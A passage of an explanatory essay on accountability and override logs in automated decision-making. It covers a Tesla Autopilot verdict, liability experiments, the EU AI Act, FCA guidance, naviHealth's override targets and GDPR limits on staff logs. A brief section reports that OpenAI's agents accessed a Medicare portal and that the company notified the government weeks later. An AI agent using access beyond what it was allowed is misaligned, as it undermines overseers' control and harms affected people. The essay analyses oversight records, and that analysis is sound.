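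Other facts could change how much responsibility she bears. If the full supplier record was one tap away, she could have found the mistake, and the investigator has to ask whether her job required her to check it and whether she had time. If the screen had shown an account ending in 9053 beside an invoice ending in 2207, blaming her would be much fairer. But if she had already complained twice about the cut-off names, her managers knew of the danger and kept using the screen. Any such complaints would probably be in her email, not in the agent's log.

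The publisher could also test whether other people would have noticed the mistake. Suppose it shows 40 finance officers from other firms the same request among ordinary payments, and two stop it. When the screen shows the full name and both account numbers, 24 stop it. The better screen raises the chance of catching the mistake from 5% to 60%, so the design probably mattered far more than this officer's diligence.

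A test like this can't show what people ought to do. Most of the testers in Anthropic's study approved plainly dangerous commands, and a mistake can be careless even when most people make it. If most people miss a danger that is visible on the screen, the investigator still has to find out whether they were careless or whether approval fatigue and the pace of work made careful checking unrealistic.

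Some of the legal questions don't depend on blame. The publisher still owes Harlow Print £4,800, whatever its agent did. In many legal systems, the publisher could also require Harlow Paint to return the money paid by mistake. If Harlow Paint has gone out of business, the publisher may try to recover the loss from the developer, and the result will probably depend on their contract.

### Benavides v. Tesla

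In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury had to decide what an override meant after a fatal crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), he went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was seriously injured.

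McGee had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and set its cruise control to 45 miles an hour. Data from the car showed that he then raised the speed to 62 himself, as CleanTechnica's *Florida judge denies Tesla motion for summary judgement in wrongful death suit* (2025) explains. He did this by pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. He said the car gave him no warning before the crash.

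Both sides could accept that record and still disagree about what caused the crash. According to *Benavides v. Tesla*, a CarComplaints article, Tesla argued that Autopilot had nothing to do with the crash because pressing the accelerator had overridden it. The plaintiffs argued that an Autopilot malfunction was one of the causes. The data showed that McGee had pressed the pedal, but not that he understood which of the car's functions he was giving up. He testified that he still expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

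Tesla asked for *summary judgment*, a ruling that the plaintiffs couldn't win even if a jury accepted their evidence. It also asked the court to exclude three of their experts (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions*). In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation but let other claims go to trial. She reasoned that McGee's admission that he had driven unsafely didn't automatically make him solely responsible, particularly given what he had expected Autopilot to do (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). The claim that Tesla had failed to warn drivers survived partly because drivers might struggle to find information about Autopilot's risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen.

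### The dispute over the crash data

The plaintiffs also wanted what Tesla called a collision snapshot. According to The Spokesman-Review, it showed what the car's cameras had detected before the crash, including Benavides Leon. Electrek (2025), a news site sharply critical of Tesla's conduct, reported from the trial transcripts that the car uploaded the snapshot within about three minutes, then deleted its own copy after Tesla's server acknowledged receiving it.

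Tesla said during the lawsuit that it couldn't find the data. PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* reports that in 2024 the plaintiffs' side recovered the car's control units from the Florida Highway Patrol, and Tesla suggested switching them on to see what remained. A hacker helping the plaintiffs advised against it. Starting up a computer can overwrite data, so investigators normally work from a copy.

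FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling* (2025) quotes the Washington Post's account, in which the hacker examined a forensic copy and within minutes found data marked for deletion, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla's lawyers denied that the company had deliberately hidden anything.

The confirmation proved that the data had once reached Tesla's server. Even after someone has deleted the files, an investigator can use a log of transfers to find out whom to ask for another copy. The case also shows the danger of leaving one party with the only accessible record of an accident for which it might have to pay.

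### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports. The compensation came to about $129 million in total, and Tesla had to pay its share:

0.33 × $129 million = $42.6 million

The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in *punitive damages*, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing its total to about $243 million. The remaining $86 million or so of compensation corresponded to McGee's share of the fault. He wasn't a defendant at the trial because the plaintiffs had sued him separately and settled, according to Fortune (2025).

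Tesla therefore received by far the larger bill, despite having the smaller share of the fault. The percentages divided only the compensation, while the punitive damages depended on the jury's view of Tesla's conduct. Juries don't normally explain their verdicts, so we can't say how much the crash data influenced this one.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs defended the verdict by arguing that the jury had heard enough evidence of defects and of a driver misled about Autopilot's safety. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, filed with three other organisations, supports Tesla. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that in November Tesla was still asking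 the appeal court to throw out the verdict and blaming McGee's recklessness. The appeal could therefore change the division of fault, and one jury's verdict doesn't bind courts hearing other crash cases.

### How people assign blame in experiments

In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked participants to assign blame for hypothetical fatal crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car, with one driving and the other able to override. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether person or machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the person. The *Benavides* jury's division of fault fits this pattern, but the jurors had sat through a trial and had far more information than the participants, who read only short descriptions.

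Other experiments have tested what happens when a doctor disagrees with an AI system. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 American adults to act as jurors in a patient's lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, about 73% of participants sided with the patient if an AI system had found the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. In the lung-cancer case, the figures were about 79% and 64%.

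The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but participants judged her more harshly when a record showed that she had overridden a correct AI warning. When the AI had also missed the problem, they judged her not much less harshly than when she had used no AI. They tended to be more lenient when told how often the AI was wrong.

That information helps because courts see an unrepresentative selection of overrides. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans, ten of which show a real bleed. A radiologist correctly overrides 88 of the 90 false alarms and wrongly overrides one real warning. Of her 89 overrides, only the wrong one can lead to a lawsuit over a missed bleed. Jurors who see that case alone will probably think she was reckless to disagree with the AI.

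If radiologists expect this, they may protect themselves by accepting every warning, and patients will have tests they don't need. Logging overrides for review would then discourage radiologists from making them. A hospital can reduce the problem by tracking how often its staff's overrides turn out to be right.

In an earlier study, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia and colleagues gave 2,000 American adults stories about a physician's choice of treatment. Participants judged physicians less liable when they followed AI advice to provide standard care. Physicians got no similar protection when they rejected AI advice to do something unusual and provided standard care instead. This study also used short written scenarios, so the studies are better evidence of how people react to a record than of how real cases will end.

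### Records that nobody acts on

OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, on 18 June 2026. The company discovered this in August and notified the government on 10 September. It must have had some record of the access, since it could later identify the date.

OpenAI notified the government 84 days after the access, and at least 44 of those days passed before OpenAI discovered it. If the discovery was on 1 August, OpenAI took 40 days to notify the government, but if it was on 31 August, it took ten. In the first case, people who knew about the access would have waited nearly six weeks to report it. In the second, the main problem would be that nobody had found it all summer.

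Deciding who was responsible for the delay therefore requires a record of what both people and agents did. An investigator would need to know when an alert first appeared, who saw it, whom they told and who decided when to notify the government. Companies that log every agent action may still leave these human decisions scattered across chats and meetings.

The order of inquiry applies to each stage. Different people may have been in a position to stop the access, find it sooner and report it sooner. A company that never assigned anyone to review the logs can't fairly blame an engineer for not reviewing them.

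### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include programs that public authorities use to decide who can receive benefits, and certain AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act calls the developer the "provider", and four of its articles deal directly with logs and oversight:

- *Article 12* requires that a high-risk system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system is working.
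- *Article 14* requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.
- *Article 19* requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law says otherwise.
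- *Article 26* requires deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep the logs under their control for at least six months, with the same exception.

Most of these duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products. The 2026 Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

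Article 26 nearly matches the reply to Elish and Green, because it requires that the named overseer have authority and support. It doesn't mention time, but an office could hardly claim to support an official who has 30 seconds for each case. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to override the system, but it doesn't require anyone to test whether their overrides improve its results. Green wanted that evidence before an agency adopts a program.

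The logging duties also leave gaps. Article 12 requires logs to identify the people who checked a result only for certain systems that recognise people from a distance, for example by their faces. For other systems, it doesn't explicitly require a copy of the approval screen. If a claimant challenges a decision after seven months, the office may have lawfully deleted the log, unless another law required the office to keep it longer.

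Many autonomous systems fall outside these duties. An agent that pays a publisher's suppliers probably isn't high-risk under the Act, and cars come under separate vehicle rules.

### The FCA's findings on oversight

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, and its financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), relies on existing rules. On 19 October 2026 it published examples of good and poor practice in firms' use of AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) explains that they include 20 short case studies and create no new requirements. In the FCA's view, firms remain responsible for the results of AI they use, including AI from another company.

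The regulator shares some of Green's doubts. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), it warned that human review can create a false sense of comfort while problems with the model remain, and that oversight can become a box-ticking exercise. According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), a firm that depends on human intervention to prevent poor results should consider whether the model, or the way the firm uses it, needs to change.

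The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* describes firms that deployed AI before deciding who would govern it. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate them or challenge a decision, and weak approval processes left gaps in the records. The FCA expects senior managers to be personally accountable for AI systems, and firms to report significant AI failures and near-misses, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*. An override that stops a large wrong payment could count as a near-miss. Because it causes no loss, the firm may never learn of it unless someone reviews the override log.

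*AI In Financial Services* (The Legal 500, 2026) describes a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA in which 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. For the outside systems that mattered most to their business, 81% of respondents relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. A firm that does this may be responsible to its customers for an agent whose logs it can't inspect.

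### What the duties leave undecided about liability

Under the AI Act, authorities can fine companies that breach the duties above up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (whichever is higher, for larger companies). The Act doesn't specify who must compensate a person harmed by an AI system. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, so many claims will depend on national law.

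A newer EU directive on defective products fills part of the gap. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A person who suffers injury, property damage or loss of data can claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving that it was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. A manufacturer that couldn't produce its crash data would therefore be in a much weaker position.

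But the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help the publisher recover its £4,800. It also wouldn't help the woman whose housing benefit stopped because a program miscounted her income. She would have to appeal or bring another claim against the authority.

The AI Act's duties also do not determine how a court should treat compliance. A benefits office might train its officials and keep every log but still make a wrong decision, or lose its logs after making a right one. A breach may support a claim of carelessness, but the claimant would usually still have to show that the breach caused her loss. The Act has no formula for dividing the loss between a developer whose prompt omitted a fact and a deployer that gave its staff six seconds to read the prompt.

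The FCA's approach is clearer about who answers to the customer. The firm is responsible even if the fault lay in a vendor's model, and its contract with the vendor determines whether it can recover its costs from the vendor. A senior manager's accountability to the regulator doesn't by itself give a customer the right to sue that manager.

Responsibility is less settled for personal agents, such as one that buys a child's boots. The FCA and three other British regulators said on 30 October 2026 that an agent's autonomy doesn't reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it. They asked businesses to consider how users authorise an agent's actions, who is accountable and how users can get redress, according to The Legal 500. They didn't specify how much of the loss a user should bear after approving a prompt that didn't mention the consequence.

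A company that buys an agent can settle some questions of responsibility in advance. Its contract can specify who keeps the logs and for how long, how quickly each side must hand them over after an incident, and who pays when a person approves an action that the screen did not describe.

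## Limiting what the log reveals about its users

A log that identifies who overrode a decision also records how that person works. Managers can use it to count how often each employee disagrees with the system, and lawyers may demand it years later. Employees who know this may override less often, which would make the log a poor guide to what they think of the system.

### Care coordinators at naviHealth

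naviHealth, which the American insurer UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages patients' care after they leave hospital. Its software, nH Predict, compares each patient with a database of six million others and estimates how long they will need to stay in a nursing home. Care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, follow the patient's progress. If coverage may end, a physician makes the decision.

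In a series for the medical news site STAT, Ross and Herman (2023) reported from internal documents that naviHealth set coordinators a target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the software's predictions in 2022 and within 1% in 2023. Coordinators had to log their conversations about patients for managers to audit, and a staff presentation showed their monthly performance against the target.

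The target limited the total number of days a coordinator's patients stayed, not the number of overrides. If the software predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay 101 days between them. If one patient needed five extra days because of an infection, the other nine had to leave a total of four days early for the coordinator to meet the target. A coordinator could therefore miss the target because of one patient whose longer stay was plainly justified.

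Former coordinators said that when they dared to request a longer stay, most of their requests failed. One of them, Amber Lynch, said naviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including this target, and for filing documents late.

UnitedHealth replied that naviHealth neither used the tool to deny care nor gave staff an incentive to do so. The company said that physicians make adverse decisions using Medicare's criteria. It also said that the target was one of several measures, and that supervisors would look into why coordinators missed it but would not judge anyone on that figure alone.

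The documents are good evidence that the target existed. The evidence of how managers enforced it is weaker, because the article about the 1% target relied on three former employees, who may not have been typical. But even if UnitedHealth's reply is accurate, the incentive remains. An employee who expects questions each time she misses a target has a reason to meet it, even if nobody loses their job.

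### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, and no court has yet decided whether their account is true. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims but let the contract claims continue. Those claims depend on whether the company kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

UnitedHealth Group maintains in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that coordinators can approve care or refer a case to a physician, but can't deny care, and that physicians don't rely on nH Predict when they deny it. Even if this is right, a target could affect patients, because a coordinator about to miss it might refer a case she would otherwise have approved.

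The plaintiffs also wanted staff performance and disciplinary records. UnitedHealth objected that the records were private and that it would have to search thousands of files by hand. It added that the files might not include informal reprimands and did not include managers' notes. Pressure to agree with a system may therefore be much harder to document than the agreement itself.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to produce records going back to November 2017 for the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this kind of care, but not for every naviHealth employee. The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a wider class of patients, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (Elkins, 2026, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*).

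HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* explains that the plaintiffs estimate 90% of appealed denials were reversed, and say only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Many accounts of the case instead present the 90% as the software's error rate. Out of 10,000 denials, the plaintiffs' figures would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, which is weak evidence about the other 9,980.

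### When staff must justify an override

Lisa Bannon's Wall Street Journal article *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (2023) describes a cancer nurse in California whose hospital's software flagged a patient for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. She thought the software was wrong. She could override it with a doctor's approval, but said she would be disciplined if she was wrong, so she took a blood sample she believed the patient didn't need.

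Bannon also cites a union survey of 1,042 nurses, in which 24% said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they thought were against patients' interests. Of those nurses, 17% could override it, 31% could not, and 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. Nurses with complaints may have been more likely to respond, so these figures may not hold for nurses in general.

Experiments provide stronger evidence that making overrides harder changes what clinicians do. In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested an alert that nearly blocked orders for the blood thinner warfarin alongside an antibiotic that interacts with it. The trial included 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia medical centres. Clinicians who saw the alert gave up the order 57.2% of the time, compared with 13.5% under usual practice. But the researchers stopped the trial early because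 the alert had delayed treatment for four patients.

Having to give a reason can also improve decisions. In a 2016 trial by Daniella Meeker and colleagues, some clinicians had to type a justification for the patient's record when they prescribed antibiotics for respiratory infections that don't need them. Their rate of unnecessary prescriptions fell from 23.2% to 5.2%, while a control group's fell from 24.1% to 13.1%.

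In both trials, clinicians followed the software more often when overriding it took more effort. This helps when the software is nearly always right, as it was about these antibiotics, but can do harm when there are good reasons to disagree. The effect has limits, since child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County often rejected faulty scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval to do so.

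### How a threshold creates false agreement

An official reviews 1,000 benefit decisions a month and thinks the program is wrong in 80 of them, or 8%. Her manager questions anyone whose override rate is above 3%. She can override 30 decisions without explaining herself, so she has a reason to let the other 50 stand. If she does, the log will record that she accepted 970 decisions, although she agreed with only 920.

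If 60 of her 80 objections are right, and she uses her 30 overrides on the cases she is surest about, she might correct 27 errors. Another 33 errors that she noticed will still affect claimants. Her objections average about four a day over 20 working days, so she could use up all 30 overrides by the middle of the eighth day. A claimant whose case arrives later in the month has a worse chance of getting the same mistake corrected.

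A manager who treats acceptance as a measure of accuracy may conclude that the program is right 97% of the time and lower the threshold to 1%. The next month's log may then show 99% agreement, although the program hasn't changed. If the developer uses the log to train a new version, the decisions she silently disagreed with will count as correct examples. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a similar feedback loop, in which training on the results of poor oversight reinforces the poor oversight.

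An office can look for false agreement by checking whether many officials' override rates fall just below the threshold. It can also ask officials to decide a sample of cases anonymously, before they see the program's answer. If they disagree with the program in 8% of those cases but override it in only 3% of their daily cases, they are probably withholding many of their objections.

A strict threshold also catches people by chance. An official who handles 200 cases a month and overrides 2% of them in the long run averages four overrides a month. In any given month, she has about an 11% chance of making more than six, which would put her above a 3% threshold. Her chance of exceeding it at least once in a year is about 75%.

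### The case for individual records

Without individual records, however, an office may be unable to find a careless or biased official. In this invented example, ten officials each review 1,000 claims that the program has approved, half of them from people with foreign names. The table shows how many of these approvals the officials overturned.

| | Claimants with foreign names | Other claimants |
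|---|---|---|
| Nine officials together | 90 of 4,500 (2%) | 90 of 4,500 (2%) |
| Tenth official | 60 of 500 (12%) | 10 of 500 (2%) |
| Whole office | 150 of 5,000 (3%) | 100 of 5,000 (2%) |

The office's total shows a gap of one percentage point, which a manager might dismiss, but the individual records show that one official refuses people with foreign names six times as often as other claimants. This could have an innocent explanation, such as an unusual set of cases, but without a record of who made each decision, nobody would know whose decisions to check.

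Individual records can also help staff. Researchers used such records to identify the 10% of bail judges who improved on the algorithm. An official accused of carelessness may also need her own record to show that most of her overrides were right.

Critics can accept all this and still object to using the override rate to judge staff. The tenth official's overall rate is 7%, below the 8% of the conscientious official who disagreed with 80 decisions. A manager who questioned the people with the highest rates first would start with the wrong person. It would be fairer to review a sample of everyone's overrides and acceptances, and to treat a high rate as a reason to check the program as well as the employee.

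### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

A court can overrule an organisation's promise to use a log only for safety and then delete it. The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023, alleging that the company had trained its models on the newspaper's work without permission. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had chosen to delete. OpenAI called the order an "overreach" that put users' privacy at risk, according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*.

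OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI agreed to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and to continue preserving the outputs of certain accounts. In October, OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) said the newspaper was still demanding that OpenAI keep a set of user data from April to September.

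The two sides also disagreed about what the newspapers could see. Lee (2026) explains in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* that the news organisations first asked for 120 million logs, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search that sample and hand over only conversations involving the plaintiffs' work. Wang rejected this because the other conversations could help show whether ChatGPT competes with the newspapers.

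In January 2026 Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision. He accepted that users had sincere privacy interests, but thought the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order restricting the use of the logs were enough protection. He also noted that users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose phone calls were secretly recorded.

Removing names doesn't always make people anonymous. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches with numbers in place of users' names, and New York Times reporters identified one woman from her searches. AOL's data was public, whereas the protective order limits who can read the ChatGPT logs. But those readers may still be able to identify someone who tells a chatbot about her illness, employer and home town.

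In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting conversation logs (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI denied violating the preservation order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). The company has also faced complaints for keeping too much data.

### What European data-protection law requires

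An override log usually contains personal data about both the employee and the person whose case she decided. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to both, and four of its rules are especially relevant:

- *Purpose limitation.* An organisation must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and must not then use it in a way that is incompatible with them.
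- *Data minimisation.* The data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what those purposes require.
- *Storage limitation.* The organisation may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purposes require.
- *Right of access.* People can ask whether an organisation holds data about them, obtain a copy, and learn why it holds the data, who receives it and how long it expects to keep it.

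An office that tells staff it keeps a log to find faults in a program can't simply start using the log to rank staff. It could announce both purposes from the start, but it would have to justify each one. The GDPR doesn't set a fixed storage period, so the office has to work out how long its purposes and any legal minimum require it to keep the log, and keep it no longer than that.

Two people's rights over the same log entry can conflict. In *Pankki S* (2023), a former employee of a Finnish bank who had also been its customer wanted to know who had looked at his customer data. The EU's Court of Justice held that he could learn when and why staff had consulted it. He had no right to their names unless he needed them to exercise his legal rights effectively, and even then the staff's own rights had to be taken into account.

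### Design choices and their costs

An office can keep *separate logs for safety and performance review*. Safety reviewers would see a code in place of each official's name, and someone outside the official's line of management would hold the key. American aviation does something similar. Since 1976 NASA has collected pilots' reports of their own mistakes and removed the names, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise accidental violations that pilots report promptly. Separating the logs slows investigations, and a manager may still recognise someone from the time of a decision. The office also needs a stated exception for serious misconduct, or it could identify a biased official and be unable to act. If that exception is too broad, officials would again fear that the safety log could be used against them.

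*Aggregation* gives managers team totals instead of individual figures. It removes the threshold's pressure on each person, but it would have hidden most of the tenth official's bias. Totals for overlapping groups can also reveal an individual's figure. If one report shows 83 overrides by ten officials and another shows 75 by nine of them, anyone can work out that the remaining official made eight. The office therefore has to control which groups it reports on, as well as how small they can be.

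*Restricted access* limits who can open identified records and for what reasons. It causes delays when something goes wrong at night and the only person with permission is asleep. An office can allow emergency access if it records who opened the log and reviews the reason the next day. These records form another log about staff, which also needs limits.

Fixed deletion dates reduce what a thief, a curious manager or an opposing lawyer can obtain, but they also destroy evidence. If 98% of complaints arrive within 12 months and 99.5% within 24, keeping records for a second year preserves the evidence for 15 more complaints in every 1,000. It also doubles the number of identified records the office holds for each official at any time, from 12,000 to 24,000 for one who decides 1,000 cases a month. The office could keep full records for 12 months and then only totals. It also needs a way to suspend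 deletion for the cases in a dispute, so that it doesn't have to keep everything because of one complaint.

*Giving users access to their own records* lets an official see what her manager sees and add missing context, for example that she overrode a decision because of a phone call that wasn't in the program's data. The office has to remove claimants' details that she no longer needs, and delay showing her which cases contained planted errors, or she may learn to recognise the tests. Seeing her override rate may also tempt her to move it towards her colleagues' average, so the office should show her which of her overrides turned out to be right.
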